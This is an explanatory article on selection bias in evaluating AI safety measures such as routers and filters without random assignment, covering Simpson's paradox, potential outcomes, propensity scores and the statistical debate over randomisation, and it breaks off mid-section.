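# Selection bias in testing AI safety measures without random assignment

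## What goes wrong when a safety measure is applied to chosen cases?

To test an AI safety measure, such as a prompt filter, a more careful model, a refusal rule or a warning, an evaluator usually compares cases that got the measure with cases that did not. Selection bias is the part of the difference between the two groups that comes from how a person or program chose the cases rather than from the measure. It can be large enough to make a good measure look harmful. Epidemiologists and economists have dealt with the same problem for decades, because doctors give drugs to sick people and training schemes enrol the unemployed. AI evaluators have borrowed most of their vocabulary for the problem from these fields.

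On 2 September 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced a measure of this kind for ChatGPT. It would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model (one that works through a question at length before answering), whichever model the user had picked. By 28 September the company was testing the router that does this. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router works message by message and that each switch is temporary (statement reposted by Willison, 2025). On 3 October the router began sending such messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster, unless the user had chosen a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5 Instant now did "just as well" on these messages as the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking.

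Suppose an analyst tries to find out whether the router helps by comparing the failure rates of routed and unrouted messages in the logs. The router would very probably look harmful, because routed messages come disproportionately from people in distress, and a model has many more ways to answer a distressed person badly than to get a recipe wrong. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in routers that exist to save money. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the logs simply because its queries were harder.

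### A thousand conversations

In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 conversations are high-risk and 800 are low-risk. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, sends 160 of the high-risk conversations to a safer model, along with 40 low-risk ones it flags by mistake. The usual model handles the rest. A failure is a reply that a reviewer would call unsafe. The usual model fails in 30% of high-risk conversations and 2% of low-risk ones, and the safer model fails half as often in each group.

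| | Safer model: conversations | Expected failures | Usual model: conversations | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 160 | 24 (15%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Low-risk | 40 | 0.4 (1%) | 760 | 15.2 (2%) |
| All | 200 | 24.4 (12.2%) | 800 | 27.2 (3.4%) |

The safer model halves the failure rate at every level of risk, but its overall failure rate is still more than three times as high as the usual model's. This happens because four in five of the safer model's conversations are high-risk, compared with one in twenty of the usual model's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

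The bias can also make a measure look better than it is. Suppose a measure has no effect, and users choose whether to switch it on in the same 1,000 conversations. If mostly cautious users with low-risk conversations do so, the measure might cover 760 low-risk conversations and 40 high-risk ones. The failure rate would then be 3.4% with the measure on and 24.4% with it off, so the measure would appear to prevent about six in seven failures.

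The example has an unrealistically high share of high-risk conversations, at one fifth. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. At rates like these, even a very accurate detector may raise more false alarms than true ones. If 500 of a million messages are high-risk, for example, a classifier might flag 400 of those along with 1,000 harmless ones. With the same failure rates as before, 5.0% of the routed messages would fail, compared with 2.0% of the rest. The gap is smaller because false alarms dilute the routed group, but it still has the wrong sign.

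### Where the 8.8 points come from

Statisticians separate the effect of a measure from the mix of cases by giving each case two potential outcomes. $Y(1)$ is the result a conversation would have with the measure and $Y(0)$ is the result it would have without, where 1 is a failure and 0 is an acceptable reply. The effect of the measure on that conversation is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. We normally can't observe this difference because the log holds only one of the two models' replies. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and from the 1970s Donald Rubin extended it to non-randomised data.

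Averages are easier to estimate, but an evaluator has to decide which average to use. The average effect is the change in the failure rate if all 1,000 conversations got the measure instead of none. In the example, the rate would fall from 7.6% to 3.8%, an average effect of −3.8 points. The effect on the treated covers only the cases that got the measure, which here are the 200 conversations sent to the safer model. The usual model would have failed in 48.8 of them, or 24.4%, and the safer model failed in 12.2%, so the effect on the treated is −12.2 points. This effect is larger because the classifier sent the measure to conversations where it would reduce failures most. A company needs the effect on the treated to decide whether to keep its router, and the average effect to decide whether to give everyone the safer model.

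Neither number is the +8.8 points that the analyst found in the log. Let $A = 1$ for conversations that got the measure and $A = 0$ for those that did not, and let $E$ stand for an average. What the analyst computed is

$$E[Y(1) \mid A=1] - E[Y(0) \mid A=0].$$

Now subtract, and add back, the failure rate that the treated conversations would have had without the measure, $E[Y(0) \mid A=1]$. The expression splits into two parts:

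$$\underbrace{E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid A=1]}_{\text{effect on the treated}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid A=1] - E[Y(0) \mid A=0]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

So the observed difference equals the effect on the treated plus selection bias. In the example, in percentage points, +8.8 = −12.2 + 21.0. The selection bias is 21.0 points because the usual model would have failed in 24.4% of the routed conversations, while it did fail in 3.4% of the others.

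The bias term involves only $Y(0)$, so it is the difference the two groups would have shown if nobody had built the safer model. Collecting more data does not shrink it. Ten million conversations routed the same way would give the same wrong answer with a narrower margin of error. Random assignment, the standard remedy, makes the bias term zero on average.

The notation also assumes that the outcome of one case doesn't depend on which other cases got the measure, an assumption that *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) states for logs of routed queries. ChatGPT's router violates it if the analyst treats each message as a separate case. A careful reply to the tenth message changes what the user writes in the eleventh. The eleventh may go back to the usual model, and its outcome is then attributed to that model even though another model influenced the conversation. Counting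 whole conversations, as the example does, avoids most of this problem, but the analyst must then decide how to handle a conversation that two models shared. A similar problem arises when the measure changes over time. OpenAI swapped the receiving model for many users on 3 October, so $Y(1)$ in September and $Y(1)$ in late October can refer to different measures.

### What the log has to contain

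Within the high-risk group, the plain comparison (15% against 30%) was correct because risk is the example's only confounder, a feature that influences both the classifier's decision and the chance of failure. If the log records every confounder, the analyst can compare treated and untreated conversations that have the same confounder values, then average the differences. The effect is −15 percentage points for high-risk conversations and −1 for low-risk ones. Weighted by the high-risk and low-risk shares, the average effect is −3.8 points across all 1,000 conversations (shares of 0.2 and 0.8) and −12.2 points across the treated ones (shares of 0.8 and 0.2).

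This adjustment relies on ignorability, the condition that, among cases with the same recorded features, assignment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. In symbols, this is $\{Y(0), Y(1)\} \perp A \mid X$, where $X$ stands for the recorded features. The condition is easy to violate. Suppose the 200 high-risk conversations include 100 acute ones, in which the usual model fails 50% of the time, and 100 milder ones, in which it fails 10% of the time, but the log doesn't distinguish them. The average failure rate is still 30%. Suppose also that the classifier detects the difference and routes 95 acute and 65 milder conversations to the safer model. The safer model again halves the failure rate for each kind, but it fails in 16.9% of the high-risk conversations it receives, against 15% for the usual model. An analyst who adjusts for recorded risk would still conclude that the measure does slight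 harm.

Tsiourvas and colleagues assume ignorability for their routing logs. Frauen and colleagues leave open whether the prompt and the logged context are enough, and for safety routers the doubt seems well founded, because the programs that assign the measure often use more than the prompt. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to Claude Fable, its line of highly capable public models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, those checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory of the user, files and search results. ChatGPT now carries some information between conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI described short "safety summaries" of earlier exchanges, which the system consults when it detects a serious concern. Two people can therefore send the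 same words and get different treatment for reasons that appear nowhere in the transcript. An analyst who has only the transcript has the same problem as the one who lumped acute and milder cases together.

Even when everything is recorded, adjustment also needs overlap, which means that every kind of case had some chance of getting the measure and some chance of not getting it. The example has overlap only because the classifier missed 40 high-risk users, and those misses are the only evidence of how the usual model treats such users. With a perfect classifier there would be no misses, and the 30% would be a guess. Improving a router therefore makes it harder to evaluate from its own logs, because each improvement removes some of this evidence.

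The propensity score is the probability that a case gets the measure, given its recorded features. Here it is 160/200 = 0.8 for a high-risk conversation and 40/800 = 0.05 for a low-risk one. Overlap fails where the score is 0 or 1. Elsewhere, the analyst can use the score to correct for the uneven mix by dividing each case's result by the probability that the case would end up in its group. The safer model's 24 high-risk failures then count as 24/0.8 = 30, and its 0.4 low-risk failures as 0.4/0.05 = 8. The total is 38 failures in 1,000, so the safer model would have a failure rate of 3.8% if it handled every conversation. This result is exact because the failure counts are expected values. In real data, each of the 40 low-risk conversations that got the safer model would count as 20, so one chance failure among them would raise the estimate by two percentage points.

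### A router with a number missing

In 2026, outside evaluators of Claude Fable 5 ran into these difficulties in a live product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged prompts went to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, under later versions of the safeguards, Fable 5 still hands over requests it considers dual-use, such as those in virology and toxicology, but now to Opus 5. The propensity score for these kinds of question is close to 1, so there are hardly any untreated cases for comparison, and statistical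 adjustment can't supply the missing ones.

One benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), allows a comparison of diverted and undiverted work. It gives AI agents long professional tasks and scores them mostly with fixed scripts. Because it measures task success, the comparison concerns how much the safeguard reduces capability, not how much harm it prevents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it carried out alone. The pass rate was 17.6% where the safeguard diverted work to Opus 4.8, sometimes in the middle of a task. The 5.2-point difference is not necessarily the effect of diversion, because the safeguard did not divert tasks at random.

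That conclusion depends on the share of diverted tasks that Fable 5 would have passed if left alone, which nobody outside Anthropic could obtain. If the share is 25%, diversion lowered the pass rate on those tasks by 7.4 points, and selection bias made the observed gap of 5.2 points too small by 2.2. If it is 20%, diversion lowered the pass rate by only 2.4 points, and the other 2.8 points of the gap came from the tasks being harder. Opus 4.8 working on its own passed 15.8% of the whole benchmark, a little less than the 17.6% passed on diverted tasks. This suggests that the diverted tasks were no harder than average, but the evidence is weak because Fable 5 had done part of the work on some of them.

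The sample is also small. The public set has 152 tasks, and the evaluators reported that the safeguard affected about 35% of them. Fable 5's overall pass rate of 22.0% fits a share closer to 15%, so the figures probably don't all measure the same thing. With either share, 5.2 points is between one and three tasks.

### Which cases enter the test at all

The choice of which cases to test can mislead even when the choice of which cases get the measure causes no bias. In the 1,000-conversation example, an evaluator who ran both models only on high-risk conversations would find a fall of 15 points. That result is correct for those conversations, but it is about four times the average effect, so quoting it for all traffic would be wrong.

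OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant appeared to reduce failures more on chosen test cases than in real use. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, automated graders judged the old version compliant with OpenAI's guidelines 27% of the time and the new version 92%. Failures fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of about 89%. In real users' challenging mental-health conversations, OpenAI estimated a drop of 65%. Both versions faced the same test set, so selection into treatment cannot explain the larger drop. Differences in grading may account for part of the gap, but OpenAI had picked the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad replies, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

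Selection into treatment is the harder of the two to escape, because so many ordinary ways of running an AI service produce it:

- A classifier routes the cases it flags, as in ChatGPT and Claude, and those cases are riskier than the ones it lets through.
- Customers opt in: Anthropic leaves it to businesses that use Fable through its programming interface to set up the switch to a second model, and the businesses that take the trouble are unlikely to be typical.
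- Developers release in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, which went to its free, Plus, Pro and Team plans before its Enterprise and Edu plans, so that an early comparison would have set one kind of user against another.
- People exercise judgement over individual cases, for instance when a company weighs applications like those that Anthropic invites from security professionals whose legitimate work its filters block.
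- A team tries out a new measure on prompts that earlier models handled badly, the kind of prompt around which OpenAI built the test sets in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

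## Does a fair comparison need chance, or only an assigner who does not know?

All of these ways of choosing cases depend on some fact about the case, such as a classifier's score, a customer's subscription or a prompt's bad record with earlier models, whereas a coin toss does not. If coin tosses had divided the 1,000 conversations in the earlier example, each model would have received about 100 high-risk and 400 low-risk ones, and the plain comparison would have been close to the average effect of −3.8 points.

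If a coin toss protects the comparison only because it has nothing to do with the cases, it is not obvious why assignment has to be random. An intern who divided the conversations without reading them might do just as well. Statisticians and philosophers have argued about this for more than sixty years. The answer matters to evaluators because it is often easier to find an assigner who seems to know nothing about the cases than to arrange a proper random draw.

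### Lindley's argument

Lindley (1982), in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*, argued that chance is dispensable. He was a Bayesian, a statistician who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them on evidence, and he started from decision theory. An experimenter can rank the possible ways of dividing the cases by expected utility, meaning roughly how useful each division is likely to be. Suppose the best division has expected utility $u_1$ and another has a lower one, $u_2$. An experimenter who picks the best with probability $p$, and otherwise the other, can expect

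$$p\,u_1 + (1-p)\,u_2,$$

which is less than $u_1$ unless $p = 1$. If the two divisions are equally good, the random choice costs nothing, but it gains nothing either.

Lindley didn't conclude from this that randomised trials are pointless, because he thought the danger they guard against was real. His example is another case of Simpson's paradox. Of 40 treated patients, 50% die, compared with 60% of the 40 who get a placebo. Then somebody notices that 30 of the treated patients, but only 10 of the untreated, share a feature that nobody had considered and that goes with a good prognosis. Among patients with the feature, the death rate is 40% with the treatment and 30% without it. Among the rest, it is 80% with the treatment and 70% without it, so the treatment raises the death rate by ten percentage points in both groups.

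Lindley's algebra shows what went wrong. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of patients in prognosis group $i$, $\beta_i$ the chance that such a patient gets the treatment, and $\gamma_i$ the death rate of such patients when treated. The death rate among treated patients in the trial is

$$\frac{\sum_i \gamma_i \beta_i \alpha_i}{\sum_i \beta_i \alpha_i},$$

but a new patient who is deciding whether to take the treatment needs to know $\sum_i \gamma_i \alpha_i$. With the numbers above, the first is 50% and the second is 60%. The two agree if $\beta_i$ is the same in every group, because it then cancels out. The algebra does not require a coin. Any procedure that gives both prognosis groups the same chance of treatment will do.

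Lindley's last argument drew on what experimenters do in practice. If a random draw happened to give the treatment only to men of one blood type, he wrote, they would discard it and draw again. He argued that they could instead write down a plausible allocation, check it for the same kind of accident, and use it. Lindley called an allocation "haphazard" if the experimenter judges it free of interference from any feature that affects the outcome. He considered randomising sensible practical advice because it is a convenient way to get such an allocation, but he thought the protection came from the haphazardness.

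The step about redrawing is weaker than it looks. Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, points out that most trials enrol patients as they fall ill, so nobody sees the whole allocation in advance. An evaluator who tests a filter on live conversations is in the same position, although one with a fixed file of 1,000 prompts could inspect the allocation and draw again. Ronald Fisher, who introduced randomised experiments in the 1920s, apparently did redraw on occasion, according to a colleague's testimony cited by Martinez and Teira in *Why Experimental Balance is Still a Reason to Randomize*. Even where redrawing is possible, inspection only catches accidents the experimenter can think of, and the random draw is meant to guard against the others.

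### Does every hidden difference have to balance?

People often defend randomising by saying that it makes the groups comparable in every factor that affects the outcome, known or unknown. *Causal Inference in Biomedical Research* cites a 1994 paper by the philosopher David Papineau for this view. The philosopher John Worrall attacked it in papers published from 2002 onwards. He argued that any one hidden factor is unlikely to end up badly unbalanced in a large trial, but there may be indefinitely many such factors, so the chance that at least one is unbalanced could be high. He proposed matching the groups on every factor that anyone has reason to suspect. He thought that randomising after that would be harmless but would not improve the comparison further.

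Urbach (1985), in *Randomization and the Design of Experiments*, suggested some alternatives to random assignment. A person with no medical training could allocate the patients, or the experimenter could allocate them by order of arrival or by the side on which they part their hair. Patients could even choose their own groups, as long as nobody told them which group would get which treatment.

Worrall conceded that random allocation prevents a doctor who knows the patients from steering the treatment towards some of them, perhaps without meaning to. But he thought it was "blinding (of the clinician) that does the real methodological work", and that randomising was merely one way to achieve it, so the assigner's ignorance would be enough.

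Worrall is right that no single draw guarantees balance, but a valid comparison doesn't need every feature to balance. Larroulet Philippi (2022) notes in *There is Cause to Randomize* that only the combined effect of the hidden features on the outcome has to be about the same in the two groups. Small imbalances in many features therefore matter little if their effects mostly cancel.

Senn goes further and argues that even this much balance is unnecessary, because the usual analysis already allows for imbalance. He illustrates this with a trial of a drug for bedwetting in which each of 29 patients spent two weeks on the drug and two on a placebo. The drug added 2.17 dry nights on average. Comparing each patient's results on the drug with the same patient's results on the placebo gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.91 to 3.43 nights. Treating the results as if they came from two separate groups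 gives the same estimate but a wider interval, 0.24 to 4.10 nights. The extra width allows for differences between patients. The analyst can calculate it without listing those differences, because the spread of results within each group shows how much two groups could differ by chance.

That calculation assumes that assignment to the groups was by chance alone. If someone used judgement to assign them, we can no longer use the spread within the groups to estimate how far apart the groups might be.

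### Kasy's four cases

In *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize* (2016), Kasy argues mathematically against randomising. He imagines four cases, which could be prompts scored for difficulty, with a recorded feature $x$ equal to 0, 1, 2 and 3. In his first model, each outcome is $x$ plus random noise with variance 1, and treatment adds 1. The experimenter estimates the treatment effect by subtracting the average untreated outcome from the average treated outcome, and wants the estimate to have a small expected squared error. In a second model, $-x^2$ replaces $x$.

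| Allocations the experimenter allows | Error, first model | Error, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Any with at least one case in each group | 3.2 | 20.6 |
| Two cases in each group | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| One treated from {0, 1} and one from {2, 3} | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| The middle two against the outer two | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The error of a random design is the average of the errors of all the allocations it might produce. Each row of the table excludes some bad allocations, so the average falls. Kasy proves that, in general, the best fixed allocation is never worse than a random design, and is strictly better if no other allocation is equally good. This is Lindley's argument with errors in place of utilities.

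He also proves a result that is more useful for evaluators. If the cases are independent draws from some population, any allocation the experimenter computes from recorded features satisfies ignorability given those features, whether or not the computation involves chance.

Randomising loses quite a lot of precision in a sample of four, but the loss shrinks quickly as samples grow. According to Senn, the expected loss, compared with perfect balance, is about one patient for every feature that the analyst adjusts for. An evaluator who adjusts for five features in a test of 1,000 conversations would lose the equivalent of about five conversations. Even Kasy is willing to choose at random between the two mirror-image allocations in the last row of the table, because they are equally good.

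### Can an assigner be sure of not knowing?

Urbach would accept any allocation method unless there is evidence that it will produce unbalanced groups. But an experimenter may lack such evidence only because they know little about the method. Larroulet Philippi imagines a researcher from Boston who evaluates a job-training scheme in India and assigns people by letters in their surnames, not knowing that surnames are related to caste. Urbach's standard would allow this method, but if caste affects earnings, the comparison is biased regardless of what the researcher knows.

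Experts make this kind of mistake too. In 1991 the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used people's quarter of birth to estimate how schooling affects wages in the United States. Compulsory schooling laws link birthdays to years of schooling, and they and many other economists thought it safe to assume that season of birth had no other connection with earnings. Two decades later, Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman showed that season of birth was related to other things that affect wages. Angrist and Krueger weren't running an experiment, but they needed quarter of birth to be unrelated to those other things, just as an experimenter using Urbach's hair partings would need the partings to be unrelated to whatever else affects the outcome. Until then, most economists had no reason to suspect a problem.

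AI evaluators could fall into similar traps. Suppose an engineer in London sends every conversation that starts before noon to a safer model. The engineer hasn't read any of the conversations and has no stake in the result. But much of the London morning is the middle of the night in California, and people who talk to a chatbot at 3 a.m. may well differ from people who talk to one at lunchtime.

An assigner can also use relevant knowledge without noticing. In Larroulet Philippi's example, a researcher assigns people by their time of arrival and believes the choice is arbitrary, but is really drawn to it because punctual people are likely to do well. So "I had no particular reason for choosing these" is weak evidence, even from someone honest. A coin toss also relies on an assumption, that the toss is unrelated to the cases, but our knowledge of how coins behave supports it. If people are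 assigned by how they part their hair, the only support for the same assumption is that nobody has found a problem yet.

### Where the probabilities come from

Fisher's best-known example is a lady who says she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before the tea. She gets eight cups, four of each kind, in an order drawn at random from the 70 possible orders. If she can't taste the difference, her chance of getting every cup right is 1 in 70 whatever her guessing habits, because the draw makes all 70 orders equally likely.

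Lindley thought a haphazard order would do here as well. Senn objects that nobody can say what "haphazard" means as a procedure. If it makes all 70 orders equally likely, it is randomisation. If it doesn't, some orders are likelier than others because of the experimenter's habits, and those habits become part of the experiment. Senn quotes a letter in which Fisher imagined testing telepathy by choosing the queen of diamonds and asking thousands of radio listeners to name the card. Fisher wrote that many more than one in 52 would be right, because people guess red cards more often than black. The same thing can happen when an engineer shows a reviewer pairs of replies, one from a filtered model and one from an unfiltered model, in whatever order comes to mind. If the engineer tends to put the filtered reply first and the reviewer tends to prefer the first reply, the filtered model will tend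 to be rated higher even if its replies are no better.

Bayesians don't use significance tests, but Suppes, who called himself a semi-Bayesian, argues in *Arguments for Randomizing* (1983) that they face this problem too. He describes an urn of 50 balls, of which either 15 or 35 are black. A player draws a ball twelve times, putting it back each time, and then bets $100 on whether the urn holds 15 or 35 black balls. Suppes would insist on mixing the balls thoroughly after each draw. Otherwise the probability of any sequence of draws depends on where the balls happen to lie, and he wouldn't know how to calculate it. Enough data will usually bring Bayesians with different prior beliefs into agreement, but more data may never do so if they disagree about how likely the data are under each hypothesis.

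Donald Rubin had argued in a 1978 paper that a Bayesian may leave the assignment process out of the analysis if it is a known probabilistic function of recorded values. Otherwise the analysis must include a model of how the assigner chose, and the answer can depend heavily on that model. Lindley agreed with much of this. He credited Rubin with the idea that randomisation simplifies the analysis, and admitted that a detailed Bayesian treatment of possible hidden features would "almost certainly not be robust". So the two sides were closer than their slogans suggest. Swijtink began *A Bayesian Argument in Favor of Randomization* (1982) by quoting Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, on the conclusion that randomising is worthless: "This conclusion does not sound right; and it is not right." Swijtink then offered a partial defence of randomisation in Bayesian terms.

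Kasy concedes that tests based on the randomness of the assignment need a random assignment. As a compromise, he suggests drawing at random from a shortlist of allocations with low expected error, which keeps most of the precision and still allows such a test.

### What a sceptical reader can check

The expected utility in Lindley's argument is the experimenter's alone, but a company that builds a filter usually wants to convince somebody else that it works. Suppes grants that a fixed design may be the best one for a particular Bayesian. Rivals will still suspect that it favours the result its designer wanted, and the designer may have favoured that result unconsciously. An experimenter who announces a random draw can depart from it only on purpose, which Suppes calls "a form of scientific perjury". Randomising therefore removes unconscious bias from the assignment, though deliberate cheating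 is still possible.

The economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues have since put this argument into mathematical form. Martinez and Teira discuss their work as a reply to Kasy. The model describes an experimenter who cares both about their own conclusion and about convincing an audience with different prior beliefs. A fixed allocation is best if the experimenter's own view counts for enough, but the experimenter should randomise if convincing the audience counts for enough, because for any fixed allocation someone in the audience can hold beliefs that make the result unconvincing. Kasy's optimal allocation depends on a prior, so it persuades people who share that prior.

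Martinez and Teira also answer Worrall's point about blinding. Somebody has to decide which features to match on, and nobody can make that decision blind. If an evaluator matches prompts on length and topic but not on how distressed the user sounds, that choice has already shaped the result, no matter how little the person who then assigns the filter knows.

Readers can check a random draw if the evaluator publishes the script and its random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of draws) before seeing any outcomes, because anyone can then rerun the script. The allocation alone doesn't show whether it was drawn at random, since a random draw could have produced any allocation. Publishing the script and seed afterwards is less convincing, because the evaluator could have tried fifty seeds and kept the one that gave the best results. Readers have no comparable way to check whether the intern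 divided the conversations without reading them.

### Ignorance relative to the analyst

Kasy's second result suggests a more exact answer than either "chance" or "ignorance". The assigner may use any information at all, provided that the analyst has it too and adjusts for it. Whatever else influences the assignment must be unrelated to the potential outcomes. In symbols, let the assignment be $A = f(X, U)$, where $X$ is what the analyst records and adjusts for and $U$ is everything else that goes into the decision. The comparison is ignorable if

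$$\{Y(0), Y(1)\} \perp U \mid X.$$

$U$ may be a coin toss, a line of code or a passing mood. What the assigner knows can bias the comparison only if it includes a relevant fact that the analyst lacks, and one such fact can be enough.

Dawid's *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) bases ignorability on the difference between the treatment intended for a case and the treatment it receives. Suppose the assigner marks each conversation for the safer or the usual model, but an outsider ignores the marks and sends every conversation to the usual model. If the marks still help predict which conversations fail after the analyst adjusts for $X$, the assigner used information the analyst doesn't have.

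Three ways of assigning prompts show how the condition works.

A company can apply a hash function to each conversation's ID number and send conversations with even results to the safer model. A hash function is a fixed piece of arithmetic that turns any text into a number with no visible pattern. The same ID always gives the same result, so someone with the ID and the code could predict every assignment. But the result has no plausible connection with what the user wants to talk about, so high-risk and low-risk conversations each have about an even chance of getting the safer model. The assignment is therefore ignorable even though it is deterministic. The comparison can still go wrong if another team uses the same hash to test a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), because every conversation that gets the safer model then also gets the new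 prompt. The company can avoid this by adding a secret string, drawn at random for each test, to the ID before hashing, but this reintroduces chance.

An even older deterministic rule is to treat every second patient. Chalmers (2001) notes that strict alternation removes selection bias as effectively as strict randomisation. But anyone who saw the last assignment can guess the next.

The second assigner is an engineer whom a colleague asks to try the safer model on 100 "typical" high-risk prompts out of 200. These are the same 100 acute and 100 milder cases as before. The usual model fails on 50% of the acute cases and 10% of the milder ones, but the log doesn't record which are which. The acute prompts are long and strange, so the engineer picks only 20 of them, along with 80 milder ones. The safer model, which again halves both rates, fails on 9% of its prompts, while the usual model fails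 on 42% of the rest. The apparent improvement is 33 points, but the true average effect is 15 points. A filter that did nothing would fail on 18% of the engineer's choices, against 42% of the others, and would appear to prevent more than half of all failures.

The engineer had never seen the outcomes and wasn't trying to help the filter. The comparison went wrong because the engineer judged what was "typical" from the text, while the analyst adjusted only for the recorded risk level. Having the text in the log isn't enough to fix this, because the analyst would still need a way to measure what the engineer meant by "typical", and the engineer may not be able to explain it.

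Of the three, a classifier uses the most information about risk, since its purpose is to predict it. Yet if the log holds every input the classifier used, its decisions are ignorable given those inputs. A classifier with a fixed cutoff lacks overlap, so how much an analyst can learn from its logged decisions depends largely on the cases near the cutoff. Kasy's fixed allocation avoids this problem because it spreads the treated cases across the range of $x$ and leaves untreated ones nearby.

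### Random, but still confounded

Sävje (2021), in *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness*, completely separates randomization from unconfoundedness (another name for ignorability). In his deterministic example, which resembles the hash, every case with a certain hidden marker gets the treatment, and exactly half of each type of case carries the marker. The plain comparison is then unbiased, although chance played no part in the assignment. Sävje admits that such a balance would be precarious in nature, and he thinks scepticism about deterministic assignment is sensible. The hash is more credible than a hair parting because its designers built the function to scatter similar inputs.

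His other example is the opposite case, a randomised study in which the plain comparison gives the wrong answer. Suppose no case succeeds without the treatment and half succeed with it, so the true average effect is 1/2. A random device assigns the treatment with probability 1/2 to cases it would help and 3/4 to cases it wouldn't. The study is randomised because every case had a real chance of being treated and of being left untreated. But only 40% of the treated cases are ones the treatment helps, so the plain comparison gives 2/5.

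The analyst can correct this by weighting the cases as with propensity scores, but using each case's actual probability of assignment in place of the score. The estimate then returns to 1/2 on average, even if the analyst doesn't know why the probabilities differed. This relaxes the condition in the previous section. An assigner may act on private information if it only shifts the probabilities, keeps them away from 0 and 1, and records them. For example, a safety router could send 90% of flagged conversations and 10% of unflagged ones to the safer model and log the probability each time. Even an analyst who never saw the classifier's inputs could then estimate the average effect. Ignorance alone doesn't allow this correction, because an assigner who follows a fixed rule has no probabilities between 0 and 1 to record.

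### An assigner who knows and cares

Humphreys (2016), in *Why a Bayesian researcher might prefer observational data*, found that an assigner who knows exactly how each case will turn out and wants a particular result can sometimes be better than random assignment, even though this would seem to be the worst case.

His model fits the test of a filter well. A researcher believes that one of three things is true, each with probability 1/3: the filter rescues every prompt, it spoils every prompt, or it makes no difference, in which case half the prompts go well and half go badly with or without it. Half of the prompts must get the filter. The researcher can divide them at random or let an informed agent do it. The agent is an advocate of the filter with probability $q$, and otherwise an opponent.

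If the filter makes no difference, an advocate gives it to the prompts that would have gone well anyway, and the results look just like those of a perfect filter. With two prompts, a coin produces the same misleading pattern half the time. The researcher's expected squared error is 2/9 with the coin and also with the agent if $q = 1/2$. For any other $q$, the error with the agent is lower, and it approaches 1/6 as the researcher becomes sure of the agent's motives. This is because a known advocate would never let a useless filter look bad, so if the filter does look bad, the researcher can conclude that it is harmful, which the same result from a coin toss would not show.

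This advantage disappears quickly. With $2m$ prompts and a useless filter, the chance that a random division puts all the good prompts on the filter's side is

$$\varphi = \frac{m!\,m!}{(2m)!},$$

which is 1/6 for four prompts and 1 in 184,756 for twenty. The expected error of the random test falls to 2/21 with four prompts and to almost nothing with twenty. The agent can produce the misleading pattern at any sample size, so the error of the delegated test stays between 1/6 and 2/9. Other starting beliefs can favour the agent in somewhat larger samples, for instance when the researcher is already nearly certain that the filter does nothing and knows that the agent is an advocate.

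To gain anything from the agent, the researcher also has to work out what an advocate or an opponent would do and interpret the results accordingly. Senn says one advantage of randomising is that we no longer have "to model the brains of others". An evaluator who lets a vendor pick the test prompts has to work out how the vendor would choose them and, in Humphreys's model, learns no more from two thousand prompts than from two.

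## Can a randomised test still suffer selection bias?

A randomised test can still suffer selection bias, because random assignment only determines which of the entered cases get the measure. Somebody still chooses which case to enter next, people decide whether to take part, and some leave before the evaluator has a result. If the person entering cases can predict the next assignment, they can steer promising cases into one group, so that the groups differ from the start. Holding cases back without knowing the next assignment keeps the groups comparable, but the result may not apply to the cases left out.

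### From alternation to sealed envelopes

In the 1930s and early 1940s, British medical trials commonly gave the new treatment to every second patient. Because doctors could predict this order, they could save the treatment for patients who seemed likely to do well. When the Medical Research Council tested patulin, a mould extract, against the common cold in 1943 and 1944, it tried to make the order harder to predict. It assigned volunteers in rotation to four coded solutions, two with patulin and two without.

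The Council went further in its trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, which Austin Bradford Hill designed in 1946. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* (Berger, Bour and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the first randomised clinical trial. Hill used random numbers to set the order of assignments and kept that order from the doctors. Each assignment was in a sealed envelope, and the trial's office opened it only after a panel had accepted the patient. Six months later, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 others. According to Chalmers, Hill used random numbers mainly to hide the next assignment, and Fisher's statistical theory had little to do with his decision.

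Trialists now use the term "allocation concealment" for hiding the next assignment from whoever decides which case enters next. Blinding, by contrast, hides an assignment after it has been made, for example from the person who judges the outcome. A surgeon can't be blind to which operation to perform, but somebody else can always withhold the assignment until the patient has joined the trial. But concealment can fail in practice. Doctors have opened assignment envelopes early or held them up to a light, and up to 15% of trial staff have reported keeping lists of earlier assignments.

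### How much poor concealment matters

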